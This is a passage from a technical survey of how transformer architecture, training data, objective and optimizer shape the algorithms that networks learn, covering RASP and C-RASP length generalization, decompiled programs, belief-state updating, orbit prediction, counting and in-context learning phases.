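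Another experiment comes close to a proper forecast, because two rules fit the training data but give different answers on other inputs. A transformer had to report whether all 20 bits of its input were 1. The last five bits were always 1 in training, so it could have ignored them. A rival theory, which measures simplicity by the degree of a polynomial, predicts that the network will ignore them. In RASP-L, searching the whole input for a zero takes one line, and skipping the last five positions would make the program longer. The trained transformer checked all 20 bits and made no errors when the zero was among the last five. Zhou and colleagues note that ordinary fully connected networks don't behave this way, so the result depends on the architecture.

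However, the conjecture is about behaviour, and Zhou and colleagues don't claim that a trained network's weights resemble the compiled program. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) disputes that a short program makes a task easy to learn. It argues that a large transformer with random weights mixes many computations chaotically, so training may have no useful signal until one of them starts to improve performance.

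### From short programs to counting programs

RASP-L has no complete formal definition, so it's hard to prove that a task has no RASP-L program. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with an extended version of the counting language C-RASP, whose conditions can also refer to nearby positions and to repeating patterns of positions. This language can compare counts, so it has a short program for majority. It has none for parity, because it can't test whether a count is odd.

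The main theorem concerns an idealized learner. For each length n, the learner picks a transformer that is correct on all inputs up to length n/2 and nearly minimizes a penalty. The penalty adds up the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and the amount of attention based on distant positions. If a C-RASP program solves the task, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs up to length n for all large enough n.

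The proof works by elimination. A program that works for inputs of every length keeps the penalty below a fixed limit, and only finitely many algorithms have a penalty below that limit. Each wrong algorithm fails on some input, and training rules it out once the training inputs are long enough to include that input.

The theorem therefore assumes much of what the closeness hypothesis is supposed to explain. Its learner prefers few layers, few heads and small weights because of an explicit penalty, while ordinary training has no such explicit rule. The learner also sees every input up to length n/2. The theorem shows that a preference for small transformers would be enough for length generalization, but not that gradient descent has this preference.

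Experiments with ordinary training nevertheless agreed with the theory. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs up to length 50 and tested them up to length 150. On eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages (sets of strings that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognize), the transformers succeeded when a C-RASP program existed and failed when none did. The researchers found programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. One of those four requires only remembering whether the last symbol other than `e` was a `b`, which is trivial for a recurrent network. The transformers' failure on this task is good evidence for the theory, since few people would have expected it to be hard.

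*Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) explains why we should expect transformers to fail on tasks outside C-RASP. A transformer may be able to solve such a task at any one length, but it needs more layers or larger weights as inputs grow. If training favours simpler solutions, the transformer will learn one that works only at the lengths in its training data.

*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives a polynomial-time procedure for deciding whether a regular language has a C-RASP program, so the forecast no longer depends on someone's skill at writing one. In its experiments, accuracy stayed high on much longer inputs when the language had a C-RASP program and fell sharply when it did not. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) describes C-RASP as the most predictive theory of length generalization its authors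 know, but reports that no algorithm can calculate, for C-RASP programs in general, how long the training inputs must be.

These tests ask whether any C-RASP program exists, and program length plays no direct part. They also measure accuracy, which leaves the mechanism open.

### Programs recovered from trained transformers

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, looked for the programs directly. Their method rewrites a trained transformer as an equivalent, usually enormous, program in a RASP dialect. It then deletes every line it can without changing the network's answers much, and replaces learned matrices with simple named operations where possible. They counted a recovery as successful if the final program agreed with the network on at least 90% of inputs.

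On the task of finding the most frequent token, a one-layer network became a 56-line program and a four-layer network became one of 16,201,616 lines. Both shrank to the same kind of three-line program, which computes each token's share of the input and outputs the token with the largest share. The method recovered programs from length-generalizing networks on all eight algorithmic tasks that had such networks, and on nine of 14 formal languages. It recovered none on tasks where no network generalized.

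A program recovered from a trained network is much better evidence about its mechanism than accuracy is. The program for copying without repeats was an induction head, as Zhou and colleagues had proposed three years earlier, so program length had led to a correct prediction of the mechanism. But training didn't always find the simplest version. For strings of balanced brackets nested at most four deep, the recovered program gave opening and closing brackets equal attention. At maximum depths of two and twelve, the networks weighted them differently and needed a more complicated rule to correct for it. In another copying task, in which pairs of neighbouring tokens never repeat, different networks yielded two quite different programs.

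The networks that failed on longer inputs may run algorithms with no short program, as the theory suggests. But the method can also fail for technical reasons, for example because it has to replace layer normalization with a linear operation.

### Majority and the attraction of a larger margin

Training can fail to find a construction even when it is correct, simple and close to the starting weights. A small 2026 experiment on the majority task used a network consisting of one attention head, an average over positions and a linear classifier. The network had no position embeddings, feed-forward layer, layer normalization or residual connection, and its main version represented each token with a single number.

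If the query and key weights are zero, attention is uniform, and the classifier only has to check which token has the larger share. This is the three-line RASP program from the start of the section, and a network with small starting weights begins close to it. Yet all ten softmax runs ended at a different solution, in which tokens attended more to others of the same value, with scores of about +0.55 for matching tokens and −0.55 for the rest. When trained with the Adam optimizer on only strings of length 11, the networks still classified strings of length 301 perfectly.

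A short calculation suggests why. Count each one as +1 and each zero as −1, and take a string with six ones and five zeros. Under uniform attention, every position computes the plain average, 1/11, or about 0.091. The learned difference in scores, 1.10, gives matching tokens about three times the weight of the others, so

each one computes (3×6 − 5) / (3×6 + 5) ≈ 0.57

each zero computes (6 − 3×5) / (6 + 3×5) ≈ −0.43

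and the average over all eleven positions is about 0.114. The signal is now 25% stronger on the closest possible vote, where the classifier has the least to go on. A difference of 1.10 is also the value that makes this signal largest. The runs therefore seem to have ended almost exactly where close votes are easiest to classify.

This refutes a forecast that training stops at the nearest correct solution. The usual classification loss keeps falling as a network becomes more confident in correct answers, so training keeps changing the weights even once the network gets every answer right. A forecast therefore has to account for the loss as well as the architecture. Closeness may still matter, because the learned setting is only a moderate distance from uniform attention and uses the same few weights.

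The details of the architecture also matter. Huang and colleagues recovered programs from networks that produce the answer at a separator token at the end of the input. In a one-layer network, that token matches neither the ones nor the zeros, and attending more to either would bias the vote, so uniform attention is a sensible solution.

The optimizer also mattered, since SGD performed at chance where Adam succeeded every time. With 1,024 numbers per token instead of one, SGD reached about 95% but still didn't generalize. Evidently a nearby solution isn't always easy to reach, although different step sizes might have changed this result. Accuracy also fell to about 55% when 30% of the training examples were tied votes, which the experiment labelled as zeros by convention. The model is easy to understand because it has so few parts, but it is a poor guide to how often larger transformers go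 beyond a simple construction.

### Keeping track of a changing state

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied a task that ordinary code would solve with a loop. They trained language models to follow a sequence of 100 shuffles of three or five objects and give the arrangement after each shuffle. They compared the models with four candidate algorithms:

- The step-by-step algorithm applies one shuffle per layer.
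- The associative algorithm merges neighbouring shuffles into one combined shuffle. Each layer doubles the number it has merged, so seven layers are enough for 100 shuffles.
- The parity-associative algorithm first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the arrangements, and then finds the rest by merging.
- The fully parallel algorithm needs a fixed number of layers at any length. One is known for three objects.

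Each algorithm predicts how much of the earlier input should still matter at each layer. Li and colleagues tested this by changing the first shuffle and restoring the original activations for longer and longer stretches of the input. They also trained small classifiers to read the arrangement, or only its parity, from each layer. Some models matched the associative algorithm, others matched the parity-associative one, and none matched the other two algorithms. The researchers note that these tests can rule algorithms out but can't fully confirm one.

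Limited depth is a good explanation for why the models didn't learn step-by-step simulation. A transformer can express it for short sequences, but at one shuffle per layer, the twelve-layer model used in most of the experiments could follow only about twelve of the 100 shuffles. Limited depth doesn't explain as easily why the models didn't learn the fully parallel algorithm for three objects, since the number of layers that algorithm needs doesn't grow with the sequence.

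Theory predicted the learned algorithms fairly well here. Earlier work had constructed the associative algorithm to prove what transformers can express, and some trained models seem to use it. But Li and colleagues knew of no earlier proposal for the parity-associative algorithm, so no one could have predicted it from published constructions alone.

Architecture alone didn't determine which of the two algorithms a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they were pretrained on text and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights. In some cases, two runs that differed only in the order of the training data learned different algorithms. Training briefly on parity alone led even pretrained Pythia models to learn the parity-associative algorithm, which generally performed worse on long sequences.

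### The price of not having a loop

A recurrent network applies the same update at every step, so it has the loop that a transformer lacks. If an architecture's closeness to an algorithm matters, a recurrent network should need less data than a transformer to learn state tracking. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest training set from which a network could learn to add numbers modulo m, which means finding the remainder when their sum is divided by m. They did more than 190,000 training runs and tested the networks on sequences in the same range of lengths as the training sequences.

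The table gives the number of training examples each network needed to learn addition modulo 5, with example lengths spread evenly up to a maximum. The LSTM, a recurrent network, has one layer, and the transformer has six. A dash means the network didn't learn the task even with the largest training set.

| Network and training format | Up to 5 | Up to 10 | Up to 20 | Up to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
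| Transformer, final answer only | 2,600 | – | – | – |
| LSTM, final answer only | 387 | 707 | – | – |
| Transformer, running total at each input | 671 | 14,500 | 2 million | – |
| LSTM, running total at each input | 153 | 107 | 80 | 47 |
| Transformer, running totals written afterwards | 148 | 1,100 | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| LSTM, running totals written afterwards | 2,000 | 28,400 | 68,100 | 2.1 million |

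When the network had to give the running total at each input, the LSTM needed fewer training examples if the sequences were longer, because each extra step repeated the same update. The transformer needed about 3,000 times as much data for sequence lengths up to 20 as for lengths up to 5.

The order reversed when the network wrote the running totals after reading the whole input. The transformer could then look back at both the input and its previous total, while the LSTM had to hold the entire input in its memory. So neither architecture is better suited to modular addition in general, because the format determines whether the task calls for repeatedly updating a total or looking up earlier values.

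Ebrahimi and colleagues also trained one network on all lengths from 2 to 10 and a separate network on each length, then compared how much data the two approaches needed. With final answers only, the separate LSTMs together needed 21 times as much data as the joint one, which suggests that the LSTM reuses one mechanism across lengths. For transformers the ratio was 0.82, so learning the lengths together saved no data. With totals written afterwards, the transformers' ratio was 0.28, meaning that the joint network needed more than three times as much data as the separate ones combined.

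They conclude that transformers learn a separate solution for each length. The numbers are consistent with this, but they are only counts of examples, and nobody examined the networks' internals for separate mechanisms. Every run was also limited to 250,000 training steps, so some of the dashes may reflect slow training rather than a lack of data.

The transformers that wrote out running totals still scored no better than chance on sequences twice as long as those in training, but Zhou and colleagues' parity networks handled longer inputs with a similar scratchpad. The labels may explain the difference, because they let a network find the next input by matching instead of calculating its position. Zhou and colleagues also shifted their training examples around the context window, so every position embedding received some training.

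## Can learned mechanisms be derived from an architecture's limits in advance?

Theories of training have correctly predicted how many plateaus a loss curve has, that induction appears earlier in networks with smeared keys, and that networks succeed on longer inputs when a task has a short RASP-L program. But they don't predict the numbers inside the trained network. A few studies come closer by starting from the best possible solution to a task, working out which parts of it the architecture can't carry out, and comparing what remains with trained networks.

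### Bayesian updating without the steps

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) derives the learned mechanism in advance from the architecture's limits, for transformers that predict the output of a hidden Markov model. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. The paper's model, Mess3, has three states (A, B and C) and three tokens (a, b and c). At each step it moves to each of the other two states with probability x, and otherwise stays where it is. It then emits the token that matches its current state with probability α, and otherwise emits one of the other two tokens, each equally likely.

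The best possible predictor keeps track of how likely each hidden state is, given all the tokens so far. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) calls this distribution the belief state. Bayes' rule updates it one token at a time:

new belief in a state ∝ (chance of arriving there, given the old belief) × (chance that the state emits the token)

Each update needs the result of the previous one. An attention layer works on all positions in parallel, and each head only adds up separate contributions from the tokens. Piotrowski and colleagues therefore asked what remains of Bayesian updating if every token has to contribute on its own. Their constrained update is

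constrained belief = π + Σₙ (belief given only the token n places back − π)

where π is the belief before any tokens arrive, here one third for each state. In Mess3, every further move of the process shrinks a token's contribution by the same factor, ζ = 1 − 3x, so

contribution of a token n places back = ζⁿ × (belief just after that token alone − π)

Suppose x is 0.15 and α is 0.6, so that ζ is 0.55. After a single a, the belief is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), which differs from π by about (0.27, −0.13, −0.13). One step later, 55% of this difference remains, or about (0.15, −0.07, −0.07). If the next token is b, it contributes (−0.13, 0.27, −0.13), and adding both contributions to π gives about (0.35, 0.53, 0.13). The table compares this with the exact answer.

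| Tokens | Exact belief in A, B, C | Constrained belief in A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 |
| a a | 0.73, 0.13, 0.13 | 0.75, 0.13, 0.13 |
| a b | 0.32, 0.51, 0.17 | 0.35, 0.53, 0.13 |
| A long run of a | 0.82, 0.09, 0.09 | 0.93, 0.04, 0.04 |

After a long run of a's, the constrained belief is too confident in A because each a adds the same amount, no matter how strongly the earlier tokens already indicated A.

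### Comparing the equation with trained weights

In the constrained update, one factor depends only on distance, and an attention head can supply it through its attention weights. The other depends only on the token, and the head can supply it through its value vectors. Piotrowski and colleagues used this to derive what the parts of a trained layer should look like. They then trained one-layer transformers for many values of x and α, each on about 15 million tokens, and recorded the activations for every sequence of up to ten tokens.

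- **Attention weights.** The attention that later positions pay to a token should fall by the factor ζ with every step. It did so closely, and hardly depended on which tokens were in the sequence.
- **Value vectors.** All value vectors for the same token should be parallel, and each should be shorter the more attention the next position pays to it. The trained vectors formed three clusters in the expected directions. The next position paid unusually strong attention to the first token, whose value vector was correspondingly short.
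- **Embeddings.** These should lie along the same lines as the value vectors, with lengths that depend on the attention weights. They matched from the third position on. In the first two positions they lay along the right line but pointed the opposite way, which the researchers couldn't explain.

The remaining prediction is about geometry. Plotting the beliefs for all possible sequences as points in a triangle, with a corner for each hidden state, produces a fractal, a pattern whose parts resemble the whole. The constrained beliefs form a different fractal from the exact ones. Activations after the attention layer closely matched the constrained fractal when α was between 0.2 and 0.6, with growing deviations outside this range. After the feed-forward layer, they matched the exact beliefs. Attention therefore does not compute the exact beliefs by itself.

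Piotrowski and colleagues also derived a case in which one attention head isn't enough. When x is above 1/3, ζ is negative. At x = 0.5, for example, the process never stays in the same state, so observing an a makes state A more likely now but less likely one step later. The contributions must then alternate in sign with distance. A single softmax head can't produce this pattern because its weights are never negative, but two heads with opposite value vectors can if one attends to even distances and the other to odd ones. Trained networks with one head represented the beliefs incompletely and predicted worse, while networks with two heads developed the expected opposing patterns.

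This was only partly a forecast. x and α determine ζ and the directions of the contributions, with nothing left to adjust. But the researchers had to fit the map from activations to the triangle afterwards, and the formulas for value vectors and embeddings take the trained attention weights as inputs, so they predict only how the other parts of the layer fit with those weights. The researchers also noticed the decay of roughly (1 − 3x)ⁿ in trained networks before they assumed that attention implements the constrained update, so the decay isn't independent evidence for that assumption. The need for a second head is better evidence, because it follows from a limit of softmax and didn't have to appear in the networks that suggested the theory.

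It is also unclear why training arrives at this solution, a question Piotrowski and colleagues leave open. The feed-forward layer changes attention's output before the network makes its prediction, so other ways of splitting the computation between the two might work about as well.

The equation can't be right for every process either. Suppose a process keeps emitting two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An earlier bit alone doesn't change the probabilities of the present hidden state, so its contribution in the constrained update is zero. Predicting the third bit requires combining the two before it, so a network that predicts it well must use something other than a sum of separate contributions.

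### Approaching a solution the network can't express

The exact beliefs may be the wrong target even for a deeper network. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 four-layer transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps each. A linear probe (a linear formula fitted to a network's activations) recovered the exact beliefs with an error that fell steadily during training. But in a single run of 100 million steps, the error later rose and then began to level off.

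According to Farrugia-Roberts, a finite transformer can't express the exact beliefs, so training approaches a nearby representation that it can. On the way, the activations may pass closer to the exact beliefs than they end up. For example, in one dimension, if the activations start at 10 and move towards an expressible representation at 0, their distance from exact beliefs at 1 falls from 9 to 0 and then rises towards 1.

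Farrugia-Roberts derived this model about 50 million steps into training, after the error had started rising, and correctly predicted that the error would level off. The prediction covered only the rough shape of one curve in one run. A simple version of the model didn't fit the measured errors quantitatively, and the theory doesn't determine which representation the network approaches.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

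In the belief-state studies, good prediction required the network to represent something close to the ideal quantity. On other tasks it doesn't. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on planetary positions from 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. The researchers wanted to know whether it had also learned Newton's law of gravitation:

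force ∝ (mass of planet × mass of star) / distance²

The researchers tested for the law by retraining copies of the network rather than by looking for it in the activations. They used 100 small datasets whose labels were simple functions of the true masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network that relied on these quantities should easily extend such functions to new cases. The copies generalized poorly, often giving similar answers for very different physical states and different answers for similar ones.

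Vafa and colleagues then retrained the network to predict the force itself, and used a program to find a formula that summarized its predictions. On five samples of solar systems, the program returned five different formulas, three of which didn't contain the distance. The same program recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple nearest-neighbour method with access to the true state, so the task was feasible for a method that had the right variables.

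Here the researchers specified Newton's law and its variables in advance, and they examined the network's force predictions only after retraining it. The results show that accurate orbit prediction is not enough to make a network generalize according to Newton's law. They are weaker evidence that the network had learned piecemeal rules. All five formulas describe the same retrained network. If its force predictions were simply inaccurate, a search for short formulas could return a different one for each sample, regardless of how the network had originally predicted orbits.

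Architecture has a clearer role in a simpler experiment from the same paper. Five kinds of network all learned to predict perfectly the legal moves of an agent on a line with five positions. But after retraining on arbitrary functions of the agent's position, the transformer was the least consistent at giving the same answer for the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, it scored 0.48, against 0.78 for the LSTM. One would expect the LSTM to score higher, given its advantage at updating a running total.

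### From an ellipse to a force

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure on orbits to the input format. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random embedding, so the embeddings of neighbouring positions started out unrelated. Training only partly repaired this. A linear probe of the trained embeddings recovered the coordinates with an R² of about 0.86, where 1 is perfect, and a circular orbit became four blurred clusters. Without a good representation of position, the network can't reliably calculate the distance in Newton's law.

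Liu and colleagues added three inductive biases, or built-in preferences for certain solutions:

- To preserve spatial smoothness, they gave the network continuous coordinates instead of bins.
- To make long predictions stable, they added noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with its own small errors.
- For temporal locality, they shortened the attention window, the number of past positions available to the network.

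With the first two changes, the network predicted orbits more accurately than the best version with bins at every training set size. But it didn't represent the force precisely until the researchers shortened the window to two positions.

The reason for choosing two comes from the form of Newton's laws. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration

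The first two terms extend the path in a straight line, and the acceleration, which is proportional to the force, bends it. With a step of 0.2 and an acceleration of 1, the bend is 0.04. A network given only two positions needs this correction, but one given 100 can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it, as Kepler did.

Liu and colleagues fitted linear probes at many points in each network to find out which quantities the networks represented, and reported the best result.

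| Quantity | Window of 2 positions | Window of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Size and components of the force | R² ≈ 0.999 | R² ≈ 0.9 |
| Shape and orientation of the ellipse | R² ≈ 0.9 | R² ≈ 0.998 |

Networks with intermediate windows fell between the two. Longer windows also gave more accurate predictions, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise. So the network represented the force because the researchers had removed the information required for a better method, not because representing the force was best for the task.

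Liu and colleagues had a reason to expect networks with a window of two to encode the force before they tested it. They looked for ellipses only after finding that networks with long windows predicted well without encoding the force precisely, so the ellipse result is closer to an explanation after the fact than a prediction. Neither result fully rules out the alternative mechanism, since an R² of 0.9 is still fairly high. A probe also shows only that a quantity is available in the activations, and the network may not use it.

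Their orbits were also simpler than those of Vafa and colleagues. The strength of the sun's gravity was the same in every example, so the force depended only on the planet's position. If the star's mass varies, as it did in the earlier study, two positions aren't enough to determine how strongly the path should bend. A window of two would then remove information that even a Newtonian predictor needs, so the forecast would have to specify a longer window.

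### Two ways to count

Smaller changes to an architecture can also rule out a method. In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) trained one-layer networks to report how often each token occurs in its sequence. For A B D D B B, the correct output is 1 3 2 2 3 3. They described two methods and constructed weights that implement each.

In relation-based counting, attention compares each token with all the others, and the strength of the matches gives the count. The feed-forward layer only has to read one number, so a single hidden neuron is enough. In inventory-based counting, the network mixes all the tokens together, and the feed-forward layer uses one hidden neuron per token in the alphabet (32 for a 32-token alphabet) to measure how much of that token the mixture contains.

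Softmax interferes with relation-based counting because its weights always sum to one. A head that attends only to matching tokens returns the same average whether there is one match or five. Adding a special token at the start of the sequence solves this because a single number, the start token's share of attention, can again encode the count. If the start token and each match receive equal attention and the other tokens receive none, that share is 1/2 for a count of one and 1/4 for a count of three.

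Behrens and colleagues trained networks with 14 embedding sizes and 14 hidden-layer sizes, five times each, on sequences of ten tokens. With softmax and no start token, accuracy came close to 100% only when both sizes were at least about 32. With a start token, a network with two hidden neurons reached 99.9%. Its attention to the start token varied with the count, as expected, but it attended more to different tokens than to matching ones, the reverse of the example above. The theory identified the quantity that encodes the count, but not how the network would produce it.

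The constructions specify before training how many neurons each method needs, and Behrens and colleagues interpreted the learned weights afterwards. They describe softmax's failure with one neuron as surprising, which suggests the explanation came after the experiment. An earlier prediction was also wrong. The original RASP program for this task needs a start token, but networks without softmax learned to count without one. The researchers then found a construction that counts this way by adding a shared component to every token's embedding.

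They also built a network with softmax and a start token that counts perfectly with embeddings of only four numbers. Training never found this solution, perhaps because it needs extremely precise weights. Judged by its number of neurons or the length of its embeddings, the solution would look close to the architecture, so neither measure reliably predicts what training can reach.

The forecast is also less specific when the network is large. With at least 32 hidden neurons and embeddings of at least 32 numbers, attention without softmax can support either method. The learned feed-forward weights in these networks had one dominant direction, as relation-based counting would require, and weaker signs of a separate direction for each token. Behrens and colleagues couldn't determine whether the networks had learned one method or a mixture of both.

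## When does one architecture learn several different algorithms?

A small transformer with enough neurons can implement either method of counting tokens, so its architecture alone doesn't determine which one it learns. To find out what does, researchers can keep the architecture fixed and vary the training data, training length, objective or optimizer.

### Copying by position or by content

Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, studied a copying task that two very different rules solve equally well. Each training sequence contains some random tokens, a trigger, an answer, the same number of random tokens, and the same trigger, after which the network has to repeat the answer. If each run of random tokens has length three, the answer is at position 5 and the second trigger at position 9.

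An induction head can do this by matching the trigger. A positional shortcut ignores the trigger's identity and copies whatever is at position (T + 1)/2, where T is the last position in the sequence. In training, the two gaps are always equal, so both rules are always right. If the gaps differ, only the induction head is right.

The network in the proof has one attention layer. Each token's embedding already includes the previous token, so the architecture supplies the first half of the induction circuit. Kawata and colleagues start all the weights at zero, take one large gradient step on the value matrix and then one on a merged key-query matrix. The resulting key-query matrix contains both mechanisms added together, with strengths roughly proportional to

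shortcut for gap ℓ: q_ℓ / ℓ

induction for each trigger: (Σ q_ℓ / ℓ) / number of triggers

where q_ℓ is the share of training sequences with gap ℓ. Every gap strengthens the same induction link, but each gap strengthens a different positional link. The balance therefore depends on what the paper calls the max-sum ratio:

R = (largest q_ℓ / ℓ) / (Σ q_ℓ / ℓ)

If every gap is 3, R is 1. If gaps from 3 to 8 are equally common, R is about 0.27. Kawata and colleagues prove that the network handles unequal gaps correctly when R is below one threshold and fails on some of them when R is above another. Both thresholds are inversely proportional to the number of triggers.

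In experiments with this network, a wider range of gaps generally improved accuracy on unequal gaps, and many of the remaining errors were those the shortcut would make. A three-layer transformer trained in the ordinary way showed the same trend, but the transition was less sharp.

This result is a problem for any measure of closeness that depends only on the architecture. The shortcut needs a separate link for every gap in the data, while induction needs one for every trigger, so adding gaps makes the shortcut larger without changing the induction head. The number of links predicts the direction of the effect but not its size, because short gaps count for more. If all gaps from 1 to some maximum are equally common, R falls so slowly that the maximum has to grow exponentially with the number of triggers.

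### Graphs that are too deep for the network

For graph connectivity, a property of the architecture predicts which data will produce the exact algorithm. Ye and colleagues analyze a simplified transformer in which each layer can triple the distance over which the network detects a path, by joining three shorter paths. A network with L layers can therefore detect paths of up to 3ᴸ steps, which is 9 for two layers and 27 for three. They also prove that no choice of non-negative weights makes the network correct on every graph that contains a shortest path of 3ᴸ + 1 steps.

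The competing rule predicts that two nodes are connected if both have many neighbours. This works fairly well on random graphs but fails on graphs with two separate, densely connected clusters. Under the paper's symmetry assumptions, the weights split into one part that follows paths and another that counts neighbours.

The path-following part and the counting rule both grow early in training. Disconnected graphs then weaken the counting rule, because it predicts connections that don't exist. Connected nodes more than 3ᴸ steps apart strengthen it, because the path-following part can't reach them. The outcome depends on which kind of example dominates.

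Ye and colleagues trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 nodes. The networks were almost perfect on new random graphs but almost always failed on a graph made of two separate ten-node chains. The ends of each chain are nine steps apart, which is within the depth limit for two layers, so depth didn't cause the failure. When the researchers removed training graphs with shortest paths longer than nine steps, the same architecture learned to handle the chains.

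One-layer networks of the simplified type still learned the exact algorithm when the filter let through a small share of graphs beyond their limit of three steps. But when they were trained only on graphs with paths of at most two steps, they failed on longer chains. The best training set included paths up to the limit and none beyond it.

This comes closer to a forecast than most of the evidence so far. The number of layers sets an exact cutoff, which determines which graphs to remove. The researchers could check the weights of the simplified networks for the predicted change, but for ordinary transformers they checked only accuracy.

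### Four ways to continue a sequence

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on a task with more than two solutions. They generated sequences from Markov chains, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Each training set used between 4 and 2,048 ten-state chains. Each sequence came from one chain, and the network had to predict how the sequence continued.

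| | Uses how often each state occurs | Uses which states follow which |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Finds training chains with similar frequencies and predicts from them | Finds training chains with similar transitions and predicts from them |
| Inference | Predicts states in proportion to their frequency in the sequence | Predicts whatever has followed the current state in the sequence |

Retrieval works well on the training chains but poorly on new ones. Inference from transitions, which an induction circuit can carry out, works on both.

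After 839 training steps, networks trained on more than 64 chains did almost as well on new chains as on their training chains, while networks trained on few chains did much worse on new ones. With 128 chains, the error on new chains dropped sharply at around 600 steps as induction heads formed. The error then rose while performance on the training chains stayed good, so the network had learned a general method and later relied on it less.

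A weighted mixture of the four algorithms reproduced the networks' predictions almost exactly. The weights also depended on how much of the sequence the network had seen, so the same trained network can behave like one algorithm on a short input and another on a long one. A forecast of which algorithm a network will use therefore has to specify the input length as well as the architecture.

A matching mixture describes the model's outputs, which quite different circuits could produce. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) looked for the circuits by replacing the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the prediction changed. They found a different circuit for each of the four algorithms.

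Inference from transitions uses an induction circuit. Retrieval from transitions starts with the same kind of first-layer head, but the second attention layer averages over the whole sequence to build a summary of which chain produced the sequence. Later parts of the network use this summary to recall that chain's transitions.

Gibson and colleagues explain what the network learns using two thresholds in the number of training chains. Below the lower threshold, the network memorizes the chains without first learning the general induction method. They attribute this to a race between circuits. When the induction circuit forms first, it takes about the same number of steps to form regardless of the number of chains.

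Between the thresholds, induction forms first and retrieval eventually replaces it. Above the upper threshold, induction appears to last indefinitely, because the network cannot reliably store and recall the individual chains. As the number of chains rises toward this threshold, the induction phase lengthens roughly as the inverse square of the remaining distance, so halving that distance makes the phase about four times as long.

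### From a general method to a specialized one

Transformers trained on linear regression can also learn a general method and then lose it. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained some two-layer transformers on fixed sets of one to 32,768 regression rules and others on an unlimited supply. The general method, ridge regression, suits any rule drawn from the same distribution. A more specialized method stores the training rules and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples in the context.

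Suppose the only training rules are y = x and y = 3x, and the context contains the single example (1, 2.2). With the noise level used in the paper, ridge regression estimates a slope of about 1.96, while the specialized method estimates about 2.92 because a slope of 3 fits the example much better than a slope of 1. The specialized method is the best possible predictor on the training rules, but ridge regression is closer if the true rule is y = 2.2x.

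For intermediate numbers of rules, the transformers first came to resemble ridge regression and later moved towards the specialized method. A preference for low loss can't explain the first stage, and a preference for simplicity can't explain the second. Carroll and colleagues propose a trade-off that changes during training. In the Bayesian theory they draw on, the preferred solution minimizes approximately

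n × loss + complexity × log n

where n is the amount of data. Suppose a general solution has a loss of 0.30 and a complexity of 10, and a specialized one has a loss of 0.25 and a complexity of 50. At n = 1,000 the formula prefers the general solution, but from about n = 7,100 it prefers the specialized one, since the first term grows faster than the logarithm.

The local learning coefficient measures a solution's complexity by how quickly the volume of good weight settings around it shrinks as the standard for "good" becomes stricter. Estimates of this coefficient supported the explanation. The coefficient is related to an algorithm's share of weight space, but it also gives a reason for the preferred algorithm to change with time, which the share alone does not. The explanation is weakest when extended from Bayesian inference to ordinary training, where n has no exact counterpart.

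It is also uncertain what happens when there are many rules. The specialized method's advantage in loss shrinks as rules are added, so the trade-off predicts a later switch, perhaps far beyond any practical training run. A storage limit like the one Gibson and colleagues describe would prevent the switch entirely. Longer training and larger networks could help distinguish these explanations.

Either way, these experiments weaken the claim that training rarely finds distant algorithms. Under many measures, a method that stores dozens of separate rules is further from the architecture than one that stores none, yet the networks learned it when trained for long enough. The claim should specify how long training lasts, because someone who examined the same network early and late in training could come to opposite conclusions about which kind of algorithm its architecture favours.

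### The same sentences with another objective

The objective is what the training program asks the network to predict. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, compared five objectives on tasks where the training data fit two grammatical rules. One task turns statements into questions:

The dog does chase the cats that do sleep. → Does the dog chase the cats that do sleep?

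To turn a statement into a question, the network could learn to move the first auxiliary verb (a linear rule) or the main verb's auxiliary (a hierarchical rule). Given "The dog that doesn't bark does sleep", the linear rule produces "Doesn't the dog that bark does sleep?", while the hierarchical rule produces "Does the dog that doesn't bark sleep?"

With nearly every objective and task, the networks scored close to 100% on sentences like those in training. On sentences where the rules give different answers, only networks trained on language modelling, which means predicting every token of both the statement and the question, consistently favoured the hierarchical rule across all five tasks. Even their accuracy averaged only about 76% on English questions and on changing the tense of a verb.

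Some of the other objectives used a different arrangement of layers, so they are a poor test of the objective alone. Prefix language modelling gives the cleanest comparison because it can use the same type of network but computes the loss only on the question. The best version with this objective averaged 60% on English questions. It did about as well as full language modelling on German questions and on turning active sentences into passive ones. Learning to predict the statement therefore seems to help, but it isn't always necessary.

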